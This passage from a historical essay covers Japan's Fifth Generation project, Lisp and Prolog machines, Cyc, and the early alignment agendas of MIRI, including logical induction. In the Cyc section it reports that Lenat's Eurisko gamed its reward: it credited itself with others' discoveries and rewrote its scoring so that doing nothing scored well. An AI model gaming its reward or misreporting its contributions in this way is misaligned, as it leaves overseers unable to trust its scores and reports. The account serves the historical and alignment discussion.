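Bibel's fourth question is the right one for basic research, but it is hard to answer, and he did not always have evidence for his answers. He took the amount of software that ICOT wrote in about two and a half years as proof that logic makes programmers more productive "by orders of magnitude", although no comparable team had written the same programs in another language. He also expected that the economic impact would be enormous in the long run and that computer scientists would eventually turn to logic. Neither has happened in the more than thirty years since. Bibel admitted that he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979 and that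 readers might consider him biased.

In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the British computer scientist Philip Treleaven, an adviser to the European Commission, put less emphasis on the technology. He credited the project with making Japanese companies take software seriously, changing how European governments organize research, and providing a "Road Map" for computing. He conceded that its estimates for speech processing had been over-ambitious. He also noted that replacing "Logic" with "Neural Networks" in the Fifth Generation plan would make it almost identical to the plan for Japan's next programme, Real World Computing.

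This last remark has held up. Today's AI does depend on massively parallel hardware, as the planners foresaw, but it uses that hardware to run neural networks that learn from data. Treleaven said that there had been no alternative to logic when the project began, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". This is a reasonable defence of the planners' choice, though American researchers were already building AI systems in Lisp without making logic the basis of everything. It does not explain why the project took so long to test that choice. ICOT spent most of the decade on machines, languages and an operating system, and only then wrote the applications that could show whether combining logic with parallel hardware was useful.

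Nearly all the evaluators had worked with ICOT or on the same ideas, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise. Several independently said that specialized hardware had limited how widely the software was used.

### Byproducts in programming

ICOT's most direct byproduct was a family of concurrent programming languages. In the late 1980s, researchers generalized GHC and its relatives into *concurrent constraint programming*, in which processes communicate by adding facts to a shared store and waiting until the store implies another fact. Constraint Handling Rules, a language for programs that solve systems of conditions, followed in the early 1990s. Ueda also lists languages for high-performance computing, including IBM's X10. He quotes a message from the computer scientist Ian Foster, who described his group's Swift scripting language (unrelated to Apple's) as concurrent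 logic programming "in another guise".

The project's influence on constraint programming as a whole was more indirect. In constraint programming, a programmer states conditions, such as which jobs may not share a machine, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them. Colmerauer's group in Marseille had done the first work on this by 1982. In the late 1980s the European Computer-Industry Research Centre (ECRC) in Munich developed CHIP, which applied the idea to variables with a limited number of possible values. European companies had founded ECRC partly in response to the Japanese project, so ICOT deserves some credit for the institution but not for the original idea.

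In 1992, MITI decided to give the project's software away. Shapiro warned that it would "simply die" without continued support. A two-year follow-on project costing 2.8 billion yen moved KL1 to ordinary Unix computers, and Ueda's laboratory maintained the resulting compiler, KLIC, until the early 2000s. When Ueda revived it in 2016, one processor core ran its programs ten times as fast as ten cores had twenty years earlier. He concluded that old software is light, fast and worth maintaining.

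Ueda also credits simplicity with getting the hardware and software groups to agree on GHC, and says that treating concurrency, parallel execution and search as separate problems helped. He doubts that anyone can score a large project on a single scale or compare it with alternatives that nobody tried, and he thinks even 25 years is too short to judge the project's concepts. However, concepts that take more than 25 years to judge are of little use to a funder with a deadline. The organizer who invited Ueda to lecture, who was born in 1981, had always assumed the project was a huge failure but changed his mind after hearing him speak.

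### Rival programmes abroad

The project influenced research abroad before it produced any results. In the United States, a group of companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, which soon hosted Cyc. The *New York Times* linked a large Defense Department programme on intelligent systems, including self-navigating tanks, partly to the Japanese challenge. Britain set up the Alvey programme, and the European Commission started ESPRIT in 1984. Warren wrote that MCC, ECRC and the Swedish Institute of Computer Science were founded "largely following in the footsteps" of ICOT.

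Treleaven wrote that before 1981, European companies and universities had little contact, even within one country. Afterwards, he said, governments normally paid for joint research at an early stage, before companies began to compete on products. Körner and colleagues trace the European Union's present research programmes back to ESPRIT, so this change is perhaps the longest-lasting effect of Japan's project. But Japan was not the only cause. In the foreword to the European Commission's *ESPRIT 1991/92*, the official in charge attributed the programme to the rising cost and risk of investing in information technology and to an increasingly global market. Europe would probably have organized something similar without Japan's project, though perhaps later.

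Much of this reaction also came from a fear that Japan would leap ahead of American computing, which did not happen. A research agency cannot plan for such a byproduct.

### Shapiro's revival with AI as the programmer

In *GLP*, Shapiro (2026) returns to the ideas he had brought to Tokyo. The paper presents Grassroots Logic Programs, a concurrent logic language for social networks and currencies that run on people's smartphones without a central server. Shapiro writes that concurrent logic programming went out of fashion when the Japanese project ended. He considers Erlang, a language developed for telephone exchanges, perhaps its closest surviving descendant. Concurrent logic programming had produced one notable commercial product, a chat program called Virtual Places, which AOL bought in 1995. Its programmers then moved the code to C.

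Shapiro thinks adoption was slow because the techniques were too difficult for the average programmer, and that AI removes this obstacle. Claude wrote a working version of GLP from his mathematical definitions, and running it exposed errors in the definitions, which he corrected. Claude also writes programs in GLP, after agreeing with a human designer on what each part should do. GLP uses the first clause that applies and does not backtrack, so it still lacks the search that Prolog users missed.

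If ICOT lacked users mainly because logic programming was difficult, the approach may attract them now that AI makes it easier to use. But AI also makes every other programming language easier to use, so Shapiro still has to show that logic programming works better than the alternatives, which ICOT's applications failed to show in 1992.

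## Lisp and logic machines overtaken by general-purpose computers

ICOT built its own computers because ordinary ones ran logic programs slowly. American companies were already building special computers for Lisp, the main language of AI research since about 1960. Both groups of engineers wanted to eliminate the extra processing that Lisp and Prolog programs required and Fortran programs did not.

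A Fortran programmer declares in advance that a variable holds a whole number, so the compiler can choose the right kind of addition. A Lisp variable can hold anything, and each value carries a *tag*, a few bits that mark its type. To add *a* and *b*, an ordinary computer running Lisp had to go through these steps:

1. Extract the tag of *a* and check that *a* is a small whole number.
2. Do the same for *b*.
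3. Remove the tags and add the numbers.
4. Check that the result is not too large, and attach a tag to it.

Fortran needs only the addition itself. A Lisp programmer could turn the checks off for speed, but a mistake might then produce a wrong answer with no error message.

Lisp programs also consist of many small functions that call each other constantly, and each call was slow on ordinary processors. Lisp and Prolog both rely on *garbage collection*, which automatically recovers memory that a program no longer uses. Prolog also uses *unification*, which finds values for variables that make two expressions identical. For example, unifying `parent(carl, Y)` with `parent(carl, dora)` gives Y the value `dora`.

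### The Symbolics 3600

Researchers at MIT conceived the Lisp machine in 1974, partly to escape time-sharing. Large Lisp programs ran so slowly on a shared computer that people could work on them only at off-peak hours. The *LISP Machine Progress Report* describes the first processor as "very unspecialized". Most of its support for Lisp was in *microcode*, the stored low-level steps a processor follows to carry out each instruction.

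Symbolics, a company that grew out of the MIT laboratory, put more of the work into circuits. *Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) describes its 3600 family, in which every word of memory had 36 bits, including a tag. When the processor executed an Add instruction, one circuit computed the sum while another checked the tags to see whether both values were small whole numbers. If they were, the sum was ready after one clock cycle, about 200 billionths of a second. If not, the processor discarded the sum and switched to microcode that handled other kinds of number. The checks took no extra time, so programmers had no reason to turn them off for speed.

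The 3600 sped up function calls by keeping the most recent part of the *stack*, where a program stores arguments and local variables, in a fast memory of 1,024 words. Calling a function with one argument and returning from it took fewer than 20 cycles. Tags also helped the garbage collector tell addresses from numbers. The collector concentrated on recently created objects, most of which soon fall out of use. Tags required about 10% more memory and 11% more disk space.

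Moon compared a 3640 with two ordinary machines of about the same cycle time, a VAX 11/780 minicomputer and a Motorola 68020 microprocessor. The VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640 on a Fortran test. On a Lisp test, the 3640 was 2.1 times as fast as the 68020 and 1.75 to 3.9 times as fast as the VAX, depending on the VAX's Lisp system. The 3640 ran the Lisp test with full checking, while the other two had their checks disabled.

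However, Moon had scaled the 68020 down from 16 MHz to 10 MHz to isolate the effect of the design. At the chip's actual speed, the 3640's lead shrinks from a factor of 2.1 to about 1.3. Moon acknowledged that the scaling was unfair to ordinary machines and that their hardware would always be "a couple of years ahead" because of their larger market. He expected Symbolics to stay ahead in software by a similar margin.

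### PSI and PIM

ICOT's first machine was the Personal Sequential Inference machine, or PSI. In *The Personal Sequential Inference Machine (PSI)*, Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues set a modest speed target of 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS, about the same as Prolog on a DEC-2060 mainframe. They cared at least as much about memory. Prolog on DEC's mainframes could use only 256,000 words, and a program that filled this space had to stop. The PSI could hold 16 million words.

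Each PSI word had 40 bits, including an 8-bit tag. Much of the special hardware supported unification, which consists mainly of fetching values from memory and checking their types. One circuit decoded tags, a cache kept recently used data close to the processor, and a set of registers held the arguments and local variables of the current clause. The first PSI ran in December 1983, and Mitsubishi began selling it as an AI workstation in 1986.

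ICOT next connected PSI processors into a parallel prototype, the *Multi-PSI*. The only new part engineers had to develop was a network controller. Five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) followed, so that ICOT could compare designs. ICOT's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists the largest, PIM/p, with up to 512 processors in 64 clusters. The eight processors in each cluster shared one memory, and a network linked the clusters. PIM/m arranged up to 256 processors in a grid without shared memory, and two smaller models with 16 processors each tested cache arrangements.

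PIM processors also had tags and an instruction for following a chain of references from a variable to its value. *What is PIM?* reports 300,000 to 600,000 inferences per second for one PIM/p or PIM/m processor on a simple list-joining program, and about 250 million for a full PIM/p. The full-machine figure is roughly what 512 processors would achieve if none ever waited for another.

### The Warren Abstract Machine

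In 1983, the year of the first PSI, David H. D. Warren published the *Warren Abstract Machine* (WAM), a design that made much of this hardware unnecessary. The computer maker DEC had funded the work because it wanted Prolog to run as well on its VAX computers as on its older mainframes. The WAM is an instruction set and a memory layout for Prolog. A compiler translates a Prolog program into WAM instructions, which any ordinary computer can interpret or translate into its own instructions.

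The WAM is fast because full unification and backtracking are rarely necessary. Van Roy (1993), in *1983–1993*, a survey of Prolog implementation, calls the main principle of every Prolog compiler simplification: wherever a program uses one of these general operations, the compiler substitutes the simplest instructions that will do. Take the family program again, in which Carl's only child is Dora, and the query `parent(carl, Who)`. A simple interpreter tries each of the three `parent` facts in turn, unifies the arguments, and records where to resume if it has to backtrack. Compiled code can do this instead:

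1. Look at the first argument, `carl`, and jump straight to the only fact that begins with it.
2. Record nothing for backtracking, since there is no other fact to try.
3. Store `dora` in `Who`, which has no value yet.

A unification circuit has little left to speed up here. Later compilers analysed whole programs, and if they could prove that an argument always had a certain type, they left out the check as well.

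Engineers at first used the WAM to design more special-purpose hardware, including the second PSI. But Warren also helped found Quintus, which sold a WAM-based Prolog for ordinary 32-bit computers from 1984. Körner and colleagues list Cuthbert Hurd, who had led IBM's side of the 1954 translation demonstration, as another founder. They report that the WAM is still the standard blueprint for Prolog compilers.

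Van Roy's survey lets us roughly separate the gains from hardware and software. On the first PSI, a WAM program written for the machine ran twice as fast as the original interpreter. The KCM, a European Prolog machine, was 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without its special features. The VLSI-BAM, a Prolog chip from the University of California, Berkeley, was 1.7 times as fast with its special features, which took up about a tenth of its active area. But it needed only a third as many clock cycles as an earlier Berkeley chip to run the same program, which Van Roy, who wrote compilers for the Berkeley machines, attributes to better compilation.

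### Speed and price

The table compares special machines with ordinary computers on the same small programs. The LIPS figures follow from Van Roy's timings for reversing a list of 30 items, which takes 496 inferences. The last column is an average over five programs. For special machines, the year is that of the first working system, and for workstations it is that of the computer model.

| System | Year | Hardware | LIPS | Average speed (DEC-10 = 1) |
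|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC-10 Prolog | 1977 | Ordinary | 9,000 | 1 |
| PSI-II | 1986 | Special | 380,000 | 16 |
| Quintus on a Sun 3/60 | 1987 | Ordinary | 100,000 | 4 |
| KCM | 1989 | Special | 770,000 | 32 |
| SICStus on a SPARCstation 1+ | 1990 | Ordinary | 360,000 | 17 |
| Aquarius on a DECstation 5000 | 1990 | Ordinary | 1,700,000 | 71 |
| Parma on a MIPS R3000 | About 1990 | Ordinary | 3,000,000 | 140 |
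| Aquarius on the VLSI-BAM | 1991 | Special | 2,500,000 | 72 |

The PSI-II was about four times as fast as Prolog on a workstation that came out a year later. By 1990, a workstation with a better compiler had caught up with it. One PIM processor was then in roughly the same speed range as that workstation, although the comparison is loose because the PIM ran a different language.

Aquarius, a research compiler, performed about equally well on the VLSI-BAM and on an ordinary DECstation with a 25% faster clock. Van Roy warns that these programs are all small and that some inferences require more work than others. Aquarius and Parma also lost part of their advantage on large programs unless a programmer tuned them, so the commercial systems, Quintus and SICStus, are a safer guide to what users experienced. Even judged by those systems, the gap had closed within about four years.

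Prices favoured ordinary machines even more. A Symbolics computer typically cost more than $50,000 in the mid-1980s, whereas Sun launched its SPARCstation 1 in 1989 at about $9,000 without a hard disk. Moon had argued that cheap processors would not matter much, since the processor was usually less than a quarter of a system's cost and disks and power supplies cost everyone the same. His argument leaves out the cost of design. Suppose a processor costs $10 million to design. The maker has to recover $20,000 per machine if it sells 500 of them, but only $100 if it sells 100,000. Mitsubishi and its partner Oki shipped a little over 500 PSI-IIs in about three years, mostly to ICOT.

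### How long an advantage lasts

Suppose that a special machine is three times as fast as ordinary computers when it goes on sale, and that ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months. The ordinary machines catch up after *t* months, where

2^(t/18) = 3, so t = 18 × log₂ 3 ≈ 28.5 months.

If the special machine takes four years to replace, ordinary computers are by then 2^(48/18) ≈ 6.3 times as fast as they were at the start and about twice as fast as the special machine, which has been behind for the last 19 months. Its successor has to be 6.3 times as fast as the old model to regain the original lead.

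ICOT's machines followed this timetable closely. The PSI-III arrived four years after the PSI-II and was two to three times as fast, a gain that its faster clock alone could account for. A delay at the start shortens the lead even more. If the special machine uses circuits that are two years behind, as Moon expected, a threefold design advantage gives it a lead of only four or five months. Without a delay, a 1.6- or 1.7-fold advantage, as on the KCM and the VLSI-BAM, lasts 12 to 14 months. The same calculation applies to any specialized method whose general rival keeps improving, possibly including some alignment methods.

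Building the first PSI was still defensible, because in 1983 ICOT's programmers needed a fast Prolog with a large memory and no ordinary desktop computer offered one. Special processors were harder to justify after Quintus had shown what a compiler could do. The computer scientist Sten-Åke Tärnlund, who evaluated the Japanese project in 1992, thought that either building or buying hardware would have been reasonable for ICOT, and that Japan's strength in hardware made it a good place to experiment with prototypes. That is a fair defence of PIM as an experiment in computer architecture, but not as a way to attract users.

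The Unix workstations that ICOT later moved to still lacked PIM's dedicated network. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) compared PIM with KLIC, the workstation version of ICOT's language. When a KLIC program ran across several machines, its speed depended entirely on the general-purpose software that passed messages between them.

### What the machines left behind

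In 1993 Van Roy wrote that interest in special Prolog processors for their own sake had died down, as it had for Lisp machines. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy that year. Its operating system survived for a while on ordinary DEC workstations, running on a program that emulated a Symbolics processor.

The compiler techniques lasted longest, though software groups developed many of them without special machines. Symbolics programmers could change a program while it ran, inspect any error where it happened, and leave memory management to the system. Programmers now expect much of this in languages such as Python and JavaScript. Lisp machines were an early and influential example, but Lisp itself and Smalltalk, a language from Xerox, deserve as much credit. Garbage collectors that focus on new objects are now standard in Java and JavaScript. David Ungar published such a collector for Smalltalk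 on ordinary hardware in 1984, the same year as Moon's paper on the Symbolics version.

### Graphics processors

Special hardware sometimes keeps its lead. Graphics processors (GPUs) began as chips for drawing images, and ordinary processors never overtook them at that job. From the late 1990s, video game players bought tens of millions of them, which paid for a new design every year or two. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a maker whose chips are three times faster than ordinary processors at release never falls behind if it replaces them every two years.

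AI researchers benefited from GPUs, chips developed for the video game market. Drawing an image and running a neural network both involve applying the same simple arithmetic to huge numbers of values. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which made its GPUs much easier to program for purposes other than graphics. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the network that persuaded many others to take up deep learning. AI has since become a larger business for Nvidia than games.

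Besides market size, GPUs differed from Lisp and logic machines in having an advantage that software could not copy. A Lisp machine saved a few steps in each operation, and a good compiler could often save the same steps. A GPU performs thousands of operations at once, and no compiler can make a processor with only a few arithmetic units do that. Gains in the speed of ordinary processors also slowed in the mid-2000s, when higher clock rates began to produce too much heat. Lisp and logic machines had competed with ordinary processors when those were improving fastest.

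## Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Cyc ran at first on Lisp machines, but its founder, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, thought AI programs lacked knowledge more than speed. He came to this view through two of his own programs, AM and Eurisko, which both made promising discoveries and then stopped making them.

Lenat wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. He gave it 115 basic concepts from set theory and about 250 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. One heuristic was to generalize any concept that had very few examples. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for interest, and always carried out the highest-scoring one. It arrived at the whole numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. After that it produced mostly trivial arithmetic,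 until no task on the list scored high enough to be worth doing.

Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. If so, a program makes about as many discoveries as it has heuristics, and it will stop making them unless it can invent new heuristics. His next program, Eurisko, could do that. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat used it to design winning fleets for a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%, since he went through its results every morning, deleting bad heuristics and adding better ones.

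Alignment researchers would recognize some of the heuristics Lenat had to delete from Eurisko as reward hacking. One earned a nearly maximal score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any valuable idea. On some nights, Eurisko changed its scoring so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning.

Eurisko eventually ran out of discoveries too. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they can borrow ideas from everything else they know. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example of a doctor who thinks of an infection as an invading army. Bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons, so a military rule about using infiltrators may suggest a new treatment. A program can draw such an analogy only if it has a lot of knowledge about both subjects.

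The two programs were weak evidence for this conclusion. Lenat acknowledged in 1984 that AM owed much of its success to the language Lisp, in which a small change to a mathematical function often gives another meaningful function. The same kind of change to a heuristic usually gave nonsense. AM may therefore have stalled because of how it represented heuristics rather than because it lacked common sense. Other researchers could not settle the question because Lenat never published the code of either program.

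### The plan to prime the pump

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, one of the American responses to Japan's Fifth Generation project. His team planned to enter common sense by hand until Cyc knew enough to understand ordinary text. Cyc would then learn the rest by reading and, eventually, by running its own experiments. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success", so Cyc was a long shot in the strict sense, at least by his later account.

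The work had to start by hand because a program without common sense can't read well enough to acquire it by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police, but it means the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared". Only knowledge of the world settles the meaning, as in Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen.

The 1985 plan was to enter a one-volume encyclopedia into Cyc. It had about 30,000 articles, most a single paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, Lenat and his colleagues expected this to take about 150 person-years. They would first enter one example of each of roughly 400 kinds of article. Someone entering the article on tigers could then copy the one on lions and edit it.

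For each article, the team also had to enter what the writer had left unsaid. One of their test passages was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To follow it, a reader has to know that Wellington was still alive, that news of famous people's deaths spreads, and that rivals take an interest in each other. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would fall to about one for every ten articles.

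Lenat and colleagues also wrote down in advance what would count as failure. If they could not represent one article of each kind within a few years, they would rethink the entire project. If they were still far from finishing the encyclopedia after about a decade, they would replan. By 1990, the team had turned from the articles to the unstated knowledge behind them. This change was sensible because other programs lacked that knowledge, but it meant that the number of finished articles no longer measured progress, and the team did not replace it with an equally simple test.

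### How Cyc works

The team first stored knowledge in *frames*, which are like forms with blanks to fill in. Frames were awkward for statements about beliefs, or about other statements, so by the late 1980s the team had moved to a logical language called CycL. Each entry in CycL is an *assertion*. Here are three, slightly simplified:

```
(isa Rover Dog)
(genls Dog Animal)
(implies (and (isa ?X Person) (parentOf ?X ?Y)) (loves ?X ?Y))
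```

They mean that Rover is a dog, that all dogs are animals, and that people love their children. Names that begin with a question mark are variables.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) uses an example to show how such assertions combine. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the task is to infer whether the person is smiling.

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the girl.
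2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that she has walked.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

Cyc can print every step in somewhat stilted English, along with the source of each rule.

Nearly all these rules are true only *by default*, meaning Cyc accepts them unless it finds a reason not to. Lenat decided against giving each rule a probability, because dozens of people would have been making up the numbers. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. This leaves long arguments prone to error. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step independently held 99% of the time, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time.

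Rules also depend on circumstances. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in the dark, and they usually can't see each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore places its assertions in contexts called *microtheories*, each with its own assumptions. Assertions in different microtheories can conflict without making the whole system inconsistent, as Russell's paradox made Frege's. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 microtheories, and even a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

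The team tried to make each rule as general as possible. Cyc would have needed about 100 million rules to tell every common kind of living thing from every other, such as a moose from a mouse. The team instead connected it to the standard biological classification and added one rule, under which Cyc assumes that two groups share no members unless one is part of the other.

Drawing conclusions quickly was harder, because reasoning is very slow in a language that can express almost anything. To speed it up, the team stored many assertions in several forms and wrote special-purpose reasoners for them, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One balances chemical equations. Another handles chains of locations. It works out in advance everything that contains Austin, so Cyc can answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way with a single lookup.

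Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat's team eventually noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They turned it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

When Cyc was too slow for a new application, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The team often turned the experts' answer into another special-purpose reasoner. This made Cyc usable, but new fields kept requiring human work that the original plan had expected Cyc to take over.

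### The forecasts and the result

The table lists forecasts by Lenat and his colleagues. The 1990 size estimate comes from Lenat, Guha and colleagues (1990), in *Cyc*, and those for 1991, 2001 and 2016 come from press interviews. Some later papers date the 1985 plan to 1986.

| Year | Size or effort | When reading would replace typing |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 articles in about 150 person-years | No date, but perhaps in time for some of the last articles |
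| 1990 | About 100 million axioms in all | By 1995 |
| 1991 | About 10 million facts before Cyc could learn mainly by reading | 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million axioms already entered, in about 100 person-years | Lenat had "very high" hopes for the next ten years |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from online volunteers | Cyc would have learned everything humanity knows by 2011 |
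| 2016 | "Done", apart from specialist fields | No date |

The early numbers conflict partly because they measure different things. The 150 person-years assumed a typing speed the team expected to reach only later, and the 1985 article warned that the first part would go much more slowly. The 100 million axioms cover everything people commonly know, while the 10 million facts are the share Cyc would need before it could read. These two figures are consistent, because the team thought 10% to 50% of common sense would be enough. But in 1995 Lenat described the original plan as entering one million axioms, the number his team had just reached. That is a tenth of the 1991 figure of 10 million, and his article does not explain the difference.

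Lenat called the exact number of axioms a red herring, because one general rule can replace a million specific ones. He was right that the number is a poor measure of what Cyc could do, but it shows how much the plan depended on machine reading. If the first million axioms took 100 person-years, 100 million would take 10,000 person-years at the same pace.

*Cyc*, Liu's 2025 archival study, puts the final totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The effort was more than thirteen times the 1985 estimate, and automated reading never replaced manual entry. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that people still checked each axiom by hand before it went into Cyc. In a 2006 experiment, software translated English sentences into CycL, Cyc's formal language, correctly only about half the time, so a person had to check every translation.

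Liu calculates that the cost of adding an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. The knowledge already in Cyc may have started to make it easier to add more, but Liu points to a simpler explanation. Many of the later assertions probably described customers' businesses, and it is easier to copy down a bank's written rules than to work out what everybody knows about fruit.

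### Customers, secrecy and byproducts

In 1995, as MCC wound down, Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp. Until about 2010, roughly half its money came from military and intelligence agencies, and after 2016 it relied on commercial work. Only two applications are publicly documented in any detail. One was a database of terrorist groups and attacks, which closed in 2008. The other helped researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find patients for heart studies. A researcher typed a description such as "aortic valve replacement patients with a pericardial aortic valve", chose among Cyc's interpretations of it, and received the matching records.

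The Cleveland project is the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful. In 2019 Lenat said that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the total, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already there. If so, the hospital got a lot of knowledge it did not have to pay for. But it may not have needed Cyc, since a simpler database might have answered the same questions. Liu found no sign that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage over companies that sell similar services, such as IBM and Oracle.

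Outsiders had few chances to test Cyc. Cycorp released a free partial version, OpenCyc, in the early 2000s and last updated it in 2012. It withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, explaining that people were confusing it with the full system. A larger version for researchers closed in 2019. Cycorp also removed most of its technical documentation from the web. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, an admiring obituary of Lenat, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admitted that he had never managed to use it.

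Liu also found no results for Cyc on any public benchmark, including tests made of pronoun puzzles like the one about the police and the demonstrators, although Lenat had recommended such puzzles for decades as a measure of real understanding. Liu is openly hostile to the project, and Cycorp did not answer the study's questions, so Cyc may have abilities that are not publicly documented. But a pronoun test is very easy to run, and a high score would have been excellent advertising, so the lack of one is fairly strong evidence that Cyc did not do well. In 2015, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to Lenat's approach, had complained that Cycorp published too little for anyone to judge what it had achieved.

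Cycorp was profitable, had no debt and belonged almost entirely to its employees. This kept the project going for forty years, but it also meant no outside funder ever had to decide whether the original goal was still achievable.

Cyc's most widely used byproducts probably came through Ramanathan Guha, one of its leaders, who left in the mid-1990s. He later helped create RDF, a standard format for facts on the web, and Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to label things such as recipes, products and events so that search engines can recognize them. Both are far simpler than CycL. Guha's years at Cyc prepared him well for this work, though other researchers were also trying to make web pages readable by machines.

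### What language models learned from text

Lenat wrote in 1995, much as Bar-Hillel had in 1960, that statistics about which words occur together could not determine the meaning of ambiguous words like "they" or "pen" in a sentence. Large language models have since learned to determine such meanings from text alone.

A language model can learn facts from text even when writers rarely state them, as one of Cycorp's own examples helps to explain. Its staff looked for sentences like "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked what a reader had to know to understand them. They then wrote rules such as "animals have heads" and "barns have roofs". Writers rarely state these facts, but the facts affect what they write. Across billions of sentences, they mention horses' heads and barns' roofs, but almost never barns' heads or horses' roofs. A model trained to predict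 the next word makes better predictions if its internal numbers capture this difference, so training pushes the model to capture it.

Language models improved quickly on Lenat's preferred kind of test. In March 2020 he pointed out that they did poorly on WinoGrande, a large collection of pronoun puzzles. Three years later OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5%, compared with about 94% for people. Models have also learned what encyclopedias do contain. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that they now score above 90% on a popular test of academic and professional knowledge, and presents 2,500 harder questions in response.

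Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that such models were still untrustworthy because they produce plausible answers, which are not always correct. ChatGPT had answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, including explaining its reasoning down to the source of every fact, keeping track of context, and revising earlier conclusions when new information arrives. They thought Cyc handled many of these better, and they proposed combining the two approaches. A logical system could flag a model's claims that no argument supports, and a model could flag logical conclusions that resemble nothing in human writing. In *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, Marcus described the paper as a call for reconciliation between the two traditions.

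Their examples are out of date, since current models answer such questions correctly, but their point about explanations is stronger. The steps Cyc prints to explain an answer are the ones that produced it. A language model can also write out an explanation, but it may not match the computation inside the model. Correcting a false assertion in Cyc also changes later answers that depend on it, whereas correcting a language model may fix one answer and leave a related one wrong.

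These advantages are limited. A complete list of steps can still rely on a false default rule or answer a question the software has misread. In mathematics and software, language models can now get exact reasoning from proof assistants, which do not need a store of common sense. Cyc's approach can still be useful where people need to inspect the everyday or professional facts behind a decision, as in medicine or law, and those facts are stable enough to be worth writing down.

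Some researchers want to build a new resource of this kind. In *A community-driven vision for a new knowledge resource for AI*, Chaudhri et al. (2025) argue that AI still lacks a source of general knowledge that is both verifiable and widely available. They cite gaps in what language models know, robots that can't plan because they lack knowledge of the world, and fact-checking that still depends largely on human experts. There is a good case for a checked source of facts, but there is now much less reason to enter common sense by hand. Such a project could also reverse the order of Lenat's plan, because language models can already read and could draft the entries, leaving people only to check them.

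## Three alignment long shots and their record so far

The three alignment agendas are much younger than Cyc, but the leaders of two have already given up part of their original plans. The third has narrowed to a question that experiments can test.

### Agent foundations at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published its agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The agenda consists of three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps people correct the mistakes they are bound to make in designing it.

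Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing could not answer these questions. In a 2002 experiment, a search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody had expected this, and simulating the circuit alone would not have revealed it. A system smarter than its designers could find much stranger solutions, so MIRI wanted a formal understanding of the problem such a system is supposed to solve.

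MIRI took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate with shortcuts. MIRI hoped to find a similar description for intelligent agents in general. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that practice often comes before theory, but argued that some theory has to come first when mistakes can kill people. They also thought there was time to develop it, since smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away.

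### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns *logical uncertainty*, one of the topics on the agenda. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. But a computer that has not yet calculated the trillionth digit of π has to treat that digit as unknown, although mathematics fixes it. A system reasoning about another program's output is in the same position. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities in such cases:

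1. Treat each probability as a price. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.
2. Let a *trader* be any efficient program that buys and sells shares according to past prices.
3. Require that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.
4. To meet this requirement, consider a few more traders each day, and choose prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

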